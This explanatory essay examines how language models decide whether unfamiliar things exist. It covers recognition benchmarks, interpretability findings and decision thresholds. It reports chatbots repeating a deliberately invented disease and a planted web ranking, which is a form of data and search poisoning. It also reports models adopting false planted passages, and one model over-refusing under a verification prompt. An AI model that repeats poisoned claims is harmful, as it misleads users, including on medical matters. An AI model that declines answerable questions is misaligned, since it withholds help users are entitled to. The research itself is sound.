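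For famous kinds of thing, the model can be badly wrong about its users and still reach the right conclusion. For obscure and new things, the conclusion depends almost entirely on *p*. Answering "this doesn't exist" about an unfamiliar new product amounts to guessing that the user is a tester or is mistaken.

A single conversation gives a model little information about *p*. Developers could estimate it better by sampling questions about unfamiliar names and checking how many of the names were real. But training can also teach a model the wrong *p*. If half the unfamiliar names in its training exercises are invented, but only one in twenty of the unfamiliar names its users mention is invented, the model will learn to be too suspicious.

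The choice of kind also matters, because the same lamp is a bicycle lamp, a product of a particular company, and perhaps something that went on sale last week. The model should use the narrowest description for which it can reasonably estimate *r*. If a user calls the lamp "new", the model has reason to use the low rate for recent products, even if it has plenty of information about the maker's older lamps.

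### NameRank and the size of *r*

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, July 2026) introduced NameRank, a score that measures recognition rates like these. A name's score is the share of 36 language models that recognised it. Li and Shi gave each model the names of 4,685 real people and things, each with a short description such as a job and field, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. Another model judged the replies, counting a reply as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the description.

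The last column below shows the formula's result for some of these rates, assuming *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. These two values are not from Li and Shi.

| Group | Average recognition rate | Chance of existing if not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 0.85 |
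| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 0.90 |

None of these groups comes near the rate of 0.99 that made silence so informative about large countries. Even for machine-learning methods, which the models recognise very well, silence leaves the odds that the method exists nearly even. These averages include some small models, and the best models would do better. But the methods and projects on the list were prominent enough for someone to list them, so models probably recognise a smaller share of all existing methods and projects.

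Intuition is a poor guide to these rates. An Olympiad gold medal is a great distinction, but few people write about most winners by name. The website tuixue.online, which tracked appointments for American visas, had a peak audience of nearly a million and scored 0.39. Li and Shi attribute this to people passing on what the site did more than its name. Tools often score higher than their creators. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. A model that knows a tool well therefore has little reason to expect to know the tool's author.

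Models recognised news events more often when the events had drawn more public attention. Li and Shi measured attention to 258 events from 2021 to 2023 by the views of their Wikipedia articles. The models recognised 61% of the least-read tenth and 95% of the most-read tenth. Peak attention mattered much more than how long the attention lasted, which fits the idea that a model remembers what many people wrote about at once.

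Li and Shi also looked at whether models recognise names that have had time to enter the training data. The DeepSeek-V3 report made its authors findable as a group when it came out in December 2024. Models whose training data ended before then recognised 1% of them, and models with later data recognised 12%. But recognition of well-established names rose by 35 percentage points between the same two sets of models, so the newer models were generally better at recalling facts or committing to them. The recognition rate for the GPT-5 authors did not rise. A model learns little from a name that appears once in a long list of contributors, so it should not assume that it knows everything older than its cutoff.

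NameRank does not supply a value for *f*, because it scored a confident false biography zero, the same as an honest "unknown". Invented people and products scored about 0.01 because a model can hardly state a true fact about something that does not exist.

### Is there a recognition signal inside the model?

So far, we have assumed that a model can detect when it doesn't recognise a name. There is good evidence that some models have an internal signal for this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for it in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many "features". Each feature is active on only some inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable idea.

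The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

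These features also affect the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly every question, even about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

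But the "unknown" names that Ferrando and colleagues used to find the feature were Wikidata entries for real things. The feature was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. The feature indicates that the model can't recall facts about a name, whether the thing named is obscure, new or invented. This may partly explain why models in PhantomBench treated rare and invented names so similarly. To judge from this signal whether the thing exists, the model still needs *p* and *r*. "Turquoise Submarine" is almost certainly not a Beatles song, because people have written about every song the Beatles released. If a user says it is a local band's new single, the same signal is very little evidence that the song doesn't exist.

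In March 2025, Anthropic published a study on its Transformer Circuits Thread that described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response appear to be active by default for any user question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

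The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model has not learned the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which held back the refusal. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper. An invented product from a well-known company could cause the same failure because the company's name is familiar.

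Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. To get these effects, they had to change the features much more than the features vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### What models report about their own knowledge

A model may have an internal signal for whether it recognises a name and still report that signal inaccurately. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the model's internal "known" feature moved these answers only slightly further towards "yes".

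Newer and larger models do much better on invented names. Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which they knew more about, allowing "neither" as an answer. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one the model knew, a model chose the invented name or called the two equal only once. When both names were invented, the models answered "neither" 95–100% of the time.

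The models were less reliable about real names. When a model had shown that it knew only one name in a pair, it declined to choose 14–23% of the time. So a model sometimes says it has never heard of a name it knows, and using such statements as the recognition signal makes *r* lower than the model's knowledge would allow. The models' rankings also followed how widely known a name was among all 36 models, and had almost no relation to how well each model had answered about the names it knew. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since Li and Shi had only one answer per model for each name.

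A test with invented bacteria found large differences between models. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names in four sets of 50, ranging from implausible to convincing. One set combined English words ("Blue Apple") and another combined Latin words ("Corpus magnum"). A third paired a real genus with an invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and the last paired an invented genus with a real species name ("Pseudobacterium coli"). *Escherichia* is the genus of *E. coli*, so "Escherichia phantasmus" gives a model a familiar name to react to, much as Karpathy's example did.

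The researchers asked 57 models to rate their own knowledge of each bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also let the models answer that no information was available. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, while the weakest did so in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%, but this count is harsh because one version of the question offered no lower rating.

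A low rate here does not guarantee a low rate in conversation. Münch and colleagues asked models how much they knew, whereas Bang and colleagues asked them to describe invented bacteria, in prompts that treated the bacteria as real, and many models described them. The false-recognition rate *f* therefore depends on the question as well as the model, which is another reason to judge the name separately from the task.

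Lowering *f* makes recognition better evidence that a thing exists, but barely changes how much non-recognition counts against it. Suppose *r* = 0.3 for an obscure kind of thing, and a named example is equally likely to be real or invented. If *f* falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the chance that a *recognised* thing is real rises from 86% to 98%, while the chance that an *unrecognised* thing is real falls only from 42.4% to 41.3%. Models that have learned not to claim knowledge of invented bacteria are therefore more believable when they say they know one, but their failure to recognise an obscure bacterium is still weak evidence that it was invented. It would be stronger evidence only if they recognised more of the real ones.

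## Judging what a search result shows

A model with a search tool can look for the Corrick 5 on the web, in a shop's database or on a maker's website instead of relying on memory. But neither an empty result nor a page about the lamp shows for certain whether the lamp is real.

If the search tool times out or a website blocks it, the model gets no information about the lamp. This is different from a search that runs and finds nothing.

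### Three ways to read a missing record

Suppose the search worked, and a database contains no Tarnwell 3. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter analysed in 1978, anything missing from the database is false. This suits a railway timetable, where no listing for a 9:15 train means there is no such train. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is unknown, which suits an encyclopedia or the web.

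The local closed-world assumption is that some kinds of record are complete and the rest may not be. A maker's website may list every lamp the company sells now but only a few of those it has discontinued. If the Tarnwell 3 is missing from such a site, the company does not sell it now but may have sold it in the past.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for answering "no" because a source has no matching record. The source must be complete for everything it sets out to cover, and that coverage must include everything the question asks about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In the paper's example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If a complete index of the whole conference lists no such paper, the answer is "no". Finding none in the top 20 results of a keyword search, or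 in a complete index of the main track alone, doesn't justify that answer.

The same rule applies to a lamp:

| Where the Tarnwell 3 is missing | What follows |
|---|---|
| The first 20 results of a web search | Nothing certain, since the right page may rank lower or not be in the search engine's index |
| A complete list of the lamps its maker sells in Germany | The maker does not sell it in Germany |
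| A complete list of every lamp the maker had sold by last month | It was not on sale by last month |
| The same list, updated today | The maker has never sold a lamp under that name |

Even with the last result, the user may have the name slightly wrong, or another company may make the lamp. Nobody keeps a complete list of the world's bicycle lamps, so a search can rarely justify answering "no" to "Is there a Corrick 5?", though it can more easily justify that answer to "Does this company sell a Corrick 5?". A few kinds of things, such as scientific papers and court cases, do have nearly complete registers.

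A search of a nearly complete source can still provide strong evidence when it finds nothing, because the *r* in the formula for silence is then the share of real things that the search would find. Repeating the search in other words raises that share if the problem was a misspelling, but not if the search engine never indexed the page.

### CROWN-QA: is the list complete?

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA around their rule. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of problems on student records, grants, drug warnings, legal rules and catalogues. The two problems in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which never include the thing asked about, and differ only in how they describe the source. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the facts are three other titles. The answer is "no" when the titles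 come from "the master index" and "unknown" when they come from "the highlights digest".

The table shows two error rates, as percentages, for each model and prompt. The first is how often the model answered "no" when the source did not justify it, and the second is how often it answered "unknown" when the source justified "no".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
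| No rule given | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule given | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, plus step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, plus "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, plus a second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Describe what the question and source cover, then judge | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
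| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Without the rule, all three models were more likely to say "no" too readily than to say "unknown" too readily. The first row may exaggerate this, because that prompt did not define the two answers. A model could have taken "certified negative", the label for "no", to mean only that the phrase was not on the list.

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt halved its unjustified "no" answers but more than doubled its needless "unknown" answers, so the instruction shifted its bias toward "unknown". Adding step-by-step reasoning to that instruction lowered both error rates for Haiku and Gemma, so those two models did get better at telling complete sources from incomplete ones.

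The improvement depended on how plainly the text described the source. When the text stated whether the list was complete, Haiku, given the rule and told to reason, got both halves of every pair right. When only the type of source implied it, as with the master index and the highlights digest, Haiku got both right in 15.1% of pairs. In these pairs, it judged 92.9% of the complete sources correctly and 22.1% of the partial ones. Gemma, given the rule but not told to reason, treated every such partial source as complete. These models could follow the rule, but they did not recognise that a digest leaves things out.

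Models did better with complete sources that covered the wrong thing, such as only one track of a conference, than with partial sources. Without the rule, Haiku answered "no" to both halves of 67.9% of the pairs that contained a partial source, but only 13.3% of those with a complete source of the wrong scope. This is a problem for web search, whose results are usually a partial list of the right kind of thing.

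Min and colleagues also used real documents: official drug labels and paper titles from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing. On the paper titles, Haiku with the rule answered "no" in 99.2% of cases with a complete index, but answered "unknown" in only 3.0% of cases with a partial list, which was not enough to justify a "no". Qwen with the same prompt answered "unknown" every time, even with the complete index. When told to reason step by step, it answered "no" in 88.7% of cases with a complete index.

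### ClosureBench: what follows if it is?

In CROWN-QA, the model has to work out whether the source is complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) instead tells the model how to treat missing facts and tests whether it follows that instruction. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. Whether Service F may go live is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under the local closed-world assumption, it is "false" if the prompt lists permission to go live among the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and "unknown" if it does not.

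The test has 320 scenarios, each under all three assumptions, which makes 960 questions. In 128 scenarios, the facts settle the answer whatever the assumption. In the other 192, the correct answer changes with the assumption, and a model gets credit only if it answers all three versions correctly. The last two columns of the table cover questions under the local assumption. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

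| Model | All questions | Scenarios whose answer changes | Missing fact, complete kind | Missing fact, open kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

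The first column makes the models look better than they are. A program that interprets every missing fact the same way would get 70% of all questions right but fail every scenario whose answer changes.

Under the local assumption, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium erred only by answering "unknown" when they should have treated a missing fact as false. The prompt listed that kind of fact as complete and included the rule that a missing fact of that kind is false. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no errors, so the questions were clear enough to answer.

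The models showed the same hesitation in a second version of the test, where they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record already justified a denial, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information 21.8% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 45.6% of the time. A chatbot with this habit might ask a customer for more details about a lamp even though a complete catalogue shows that the shop doesn't sell it.

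### Why the two tests found opposite errors

CROWN-QA and ClosureBench test different steps in answering "no" correctly. A model must first judge that the source is complete and then conclude "no" because the item is missing from it. Models in CROWN-QA tended to fail at the first step by assuming the source was complete. In ClosureBench, the prompt specifies whether the source is complete, and several models failed at the second step.

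The form of the evidence may explain part of this. A list of three titles looks complete, and nothing in it shows that any are missing. In ClosureBench, the record has a blank where the approval should be, and the correct answer is "false" although nothing in the record states that approval was not given. The answer choices also differ, as CROWN-QA offers only "no" and "unknown" while ClosureBench also offers "true". The two benchmarks tested different models, which could also account for some of the contrast.

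But a model's errors can vary with the test. Qwen answered "no" too readily on the invented documents and "unknown" too readily on the real ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash made no mistakes about open kinds of fact in the main ClosureBench questions, but when Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and a partial one, DeepSeek treated facts missing from the partial source as false 29.7% of the time.

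A model that searches the web mostly faces the CROWN-QA problem, because search engines don't indicate what their results leave out. A company that connects a chatbot to its own catalogue can avoid that problem by attaching a description of what the catalogue covers, such as "all lamps now on sale, updated hourly". The company then needs to check that the chatbot will say "no" when asked about a lamp that isn't listed.

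### An invented disease with a paper trail

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* retells the story from an April 2026 report in the journal Nature.

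The team made the fakery obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and named the Galactic Triad as a funder. Osmanovic Thunström recalled in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section described the whole paper and its 50 participants as made up. The disease's name was also a clue, because doctors use "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

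In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. NDTV reported that Perplexity, a search chatbot, put its frequency at one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some users had asked only about discoloured eyelids, without naming bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström described a conversation in which the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before bixonimania.

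She designed the experiment to show how text from the web enters training data. But the first blog post appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint in late April, so chatbots that repeated the claim in April had probably found it by searching. A model can therefore make this error about something that was not in its training data, by trusting search results.

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. In the discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition and cited one of the fake preprints. The claim fitted the rest of the paper, since patients with more severe darkening also reported more screen time. But the researchers had not diagnosed bixonimania in any of the 250 patients, so their only basis for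 the claim was the preprint.

The journal, Cureus, retracted the article in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagreed. For the sixteen months before the retraction, anyone who looked up bixonimania could find a peer-reviewed article that treated it as real. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the disease look more real to language models, which is plausible, though she didn't measure it.

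In March 2026, two years after the experiment began, ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up and days later described it as real, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. After Nature's report, several chatbots corrected their answers. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that describes it as a fake disease. A search for the name therefore finds more pages than before, and a model that took the number of pages as evidence would be more confident that the disease is real.

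An invented claim can spread this way even faster. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and mentioned a championship that does not exist. Within a day, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After the writer added "this is not satire", the chatbots' answers seemed to treat the page more seriously for a while, although anyone can add that sentence to an invented page.

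Medical language can make a false claim harder to spot. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. The models' safeguards could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones when both used familiar clinical wording.

### How many sources are there really?

In early 2025, a search for bixonimania could have turned up two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All five traced back to one team in Gothenburg, so they were not independent sources.

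Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be real or invented. A reviewer has a 50% chance of writing about it if it is real, and a 5% chance of doing so by mistake if it is invented. One review then raises the odds that the lamp is real to 10 to 1, or about 91%. A second review by someone who learned of the lamp separately raises the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second reviewer copies whatever the first one writes, the odds stay at 10 to 1.

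Sources are independent when each author learned of the thing separately, and having different authors or websites is not enough. A buyer's photograph of the Tarnwell 3 and a shop's stock record come from separate contact with the lamp, while ten news sites that reprint a press release all depend on that release. Banchhor and colleagues had seen 250 patients, so they were a good independent source on dark skin around the eyes, but they only repeated another source on bixonimania.

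Something can be real even if every page about it traces back to one source. On the day the Tarnwell 3 goes on sale, all the coverage may come from the maker's announcement, which is still good evidence because the maker knows which lamps it sells. A model that required two independent sources for everything would reject or doubt most products on their first day. When a claim has only one source, the model should ask whether its author was in a position to know and had any reason to make it up.

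The chatbots could also have judged bixonimania better by opening the preprints, because the methods section would not look like real medicine, even if the title and summary in a search result might.

### Telling a model to verify

Developers could instruct the model to check what it finds. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *FutureBench* with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, they had Gemini 3 Flash write a passage supporting the right answer, a similar passage supporting a false one, and a third that left the question open. They then gave six models one passage at a time, with different instructions.

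The basic prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. The "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent, and to decline to answer if it was not. Verify differed from the basic prompt in a second way, because it also told the model to base its decision mainly on the passage.

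The table shows what happened when Lai and Huang replaced the basic prompt with Verify. "Newer" events came after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and "older" events came before them. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Gave the false passage's answer, newer events | Right with a true passage, newer events | Gave the false passage's answer, older events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 | Not tested |
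| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 | 80.8 → 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 | 79.9 → 86.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 91.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 | 42.7 → 74.8 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 | 33.9 → 87.0 |

On newer events, Verify made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less likely to repeat a planted answer, but the model lost even more correct answers on true passages. In the 247 cases where it stopped repeating the planted answer, it declined to answer 243 times and gave the right answer only four times. The model became more reluctant to answer from any passage, without getting better at telling true passages from false ones.

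On older events, all five models tested did worse with Verify. They often abandoned correct answers that they could give from memory. For example, o4-mini correctly named Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary from memory, and did so again when given the basic prompt and a false passage. With Verify, it gave the false name planted in the passage, Julián Castro.

The instruction to put the passage first seems largely responsible. Lai and Huang tested five models on 902 of the newer questions, using a prompt with that instruction but no instruction to check the passage. All five repeated planted answers more often than with the basic prompt. Adding the instruction to check lowered the rate from 97.3% to 95.6% for o4-mini and from 96.7% to 79.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts also differed in other wording, so these figures do not isolate the exact effect of either instruction.

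Checking could achieve little here because each model saw only one passage, with no named source, and could not search for another. A model could test whether the passage was relevant and coherent, but Lai and Huang had made sure that the false passages were both. For a newer event, believing such a passage is not clearly unreasonable. A model asked to verify a page about the Corrick 5 is in the same position unless it can look for a second, independent source.

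Another prompt warned the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told them to trust their own knowledge over it. On older events, this restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy on true passages stayed within one percentage point of the basic prompt's. But on the 902 questions about newer events, o4-mini still repeated 75.2% of the planted answers. The models had little knowledge of these events and could answer at most 10% of the questions without a passage. An instruction to trust memory can also lead a model to reject accurate reports of things newer than its training, as Gemini 3 did with correct search results.

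## Choosing between denial, acceptance and suspension

A model might use its memory and any search results to estimate a 0.87 probability that a lamp exists. The harm each kind of mistake would do determines whether that is high enough to describe the lamp as real.

### A rule with two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the thing exists. Score a right answer 1 and suspension 0. A false validation scores −*a* and a false denial −*d*, so *a* and *d* measure how bad each error is compared with how good a right answer is. On average, the three answers score:

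- accept: *p* − *a*(1 − *p*)
- deny: (1 − *p*) − *dp*
- suspend: 0

Accepting is better than suspending when *p* is above *a*/(1 + *a*), and denying is better than suspending when *p* is below 1/(1 + *d*). The model should suspend judgement when *p* is between these two thresholds.

This middle band exists only if 1/(1 + *d*) is less than *a*/(1 + *a*). Multiplying both sides by (1 + *a*)(1 + *d*) gives 1 + *a* < *a* + *ad*, so *ad* must be greater than 1. If *ad* is 1 or less, suspending is never better than both of the other answers. The model should then accept when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a* + *d*) and deny otherwise.

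Suppose that *a* = 19 and *d* = 4 for bicycle lamps. A false validation is worse here than a false denial because a user who hears about an invented battery life can't easily notice the mistake, while a user with a Tarnwell on the desk can see that the chatbot's denial is wrong. The model should accept above a probability of 0.95 and deny below 0.2. The table applies these thresholds to three of the probabilities worked out earlier for things that a model fails to recognise.

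| Kind of thing | *p* | Accept | Deny | Suspend | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.09 | −17.20 | 0.55 | 0 | Deny |
| Obscure | 0.87 | −1.60 | −3.35 | 0 | Suspend |
| After the training data end | 0.90 | −1.00 | −3.50 | 0 | Suspend |

The Tarnwell 3 and the Corrick 5 both belong in the last row. The model should suspend judgement on both, even though it rates each as probably real. If it accepted ten such lamps, nine real and one invented, it would earn nine points and lose 19.

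These penalties are made up, and changing them can change the answers. If the penalty for a false validation were less than 9, the model should accept a claim with a probability of 0.9. In the first row, the rule permits denial although 9% of such denials would be false. A developer who thought false denials were as bad as false validations would set *d* to 19, which lowers the threshold for denial to 0.05, so the model would suspend judgement in the first row too.

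### Drug interactions and pub quizzes

A user has heard that a new supplement reacts badly with her blood-pressure tablets and asks a chatbot whether this is true. Wrongly telling her that the combination is safe could put her in hospital, while wrongly confirming the interaction might only lead to an unnecessary trip to the pharmacist. With *a* = 4 and *d* = 99, the chatbot should confirm the interaction if its probability is above 0.8 and deny it only if the probability is below 0.01. If a false warning might make her stop taking the tablets, *a* should be higher.

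In a true-or-false pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, *a* and *d* are both 0, so the team should never leave a blank and should choose the more likely answer. The same is true if the quizmaster takes off half a point for a wrong answer, because *ad* is then only 0.25.

| Claim | *a* | *d* | At 0.09 | At 0.87 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle lamp exists | 19 | 4 | Deny | Suspend | Suspend |
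| Two drugs interact | 4 | 99 | Suspend | Accept | Accept |
| A pub quiz statement is true | 0 | 0 | Deny | Accept | Accept |

The rule also assumes that suspending judgement is worth nothing. But "I can't tell, but the maker's website lists every lamp it sells" is more useful than "I can't tell". If the longer reply were worth half as much as a right answer, the threshold for accepting the claim about the lamp would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and the threshold for denying it would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. A model that can suspend judgement helpfully therefore has reason to do so more often.

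### The reject option

Engineers worked out a one-threshold version of this rule for recognition systems. A machine that sorts post by reading handwritten postcodes, for example, can set an unclear envelope aside for a clerk, which is better than sending it to the wrong town. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best way to do this. The system finds the most probable reading and rejects the item if its probability is below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

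When there are only two possible readings, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so a threshold of one half or lower never leads to suspension. The condition that *ad* must be greater than 1 expresses the same point. If both errors are equally bad, suspension is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong answer is greater than the gain from a right one.

Chow also showed that you can calculate a system's error rate from how often it rejects items at each threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the sorting machine reject another 1% of envelopes. It would have misread about a tenth of these, so its error rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding up these steps gives the whole error rate without checking whether any envelope was read correctly.

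This works only if the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of item. A chatbot may therefore need different standards for accepting and denying claims, even when wrongly accepting a claim is as harmful as wrongly denying one, because it may be more overconfident in one kind of answer than in the other.

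### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why language models guess when they should suspend judgement, one for each main stage of training.

They prove that a model will make some errors after the first stage, pretraining, even if its training text contains none. They begin with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors when half come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task in a crude way, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly:

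error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (two correction terms)

The first correction is small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The second measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

Birthdays show why some sorting errors are unavoidable. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so if it never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will be missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The battery life of a lamp with a single product page is a similar fact.

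Other errors can arise because a model is poorly suited to a task, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", or because it repeats mistakes from its training text.

The proof concerns models that have had only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training, the second stage, could teach a model to abstain in the same way. They argue that post-training often fails to do this because developers want high scores on well-known tests. Most of these tests, they say, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never loses one.

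Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed graded this way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four others also gave no credit for abstaining. It distinguished multiple-choice questions, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of earning a point, from open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. "Does the Corrick 5 exist?" has two possible answers, so right-or-wrong grading rewards blind guessing on it as much as on any question.

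Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each correct answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

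This explanation does not cover every error described in the earlier sections. Test scores can reward a model for guessing that the Tarnwell doesn't exist, but why it would guess "no" rather than "yes" depends on what it has learned about unfamiliar names.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests should state a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *p* then gains on average from answering only if

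*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 when *t* is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9, and 19 when it is 0.95. At 0.75 it is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

This is the three-way rule with *a* and *d* both equal to *t*/(1 − *t*), so false validations and false denials count as equally bad. For an existence question, a target of 0.5 never makes suspending judgement the better choice, because *ad* is then 1 and the likelier answer always has a probability of at least one half. *TIAR* (2026) shows that a common training reward, +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, also sets the threshold at 0.5. This reward can teach a model not to guess birthdays, but it gives the model no reason to suspend judgement on whether a lamp exists.

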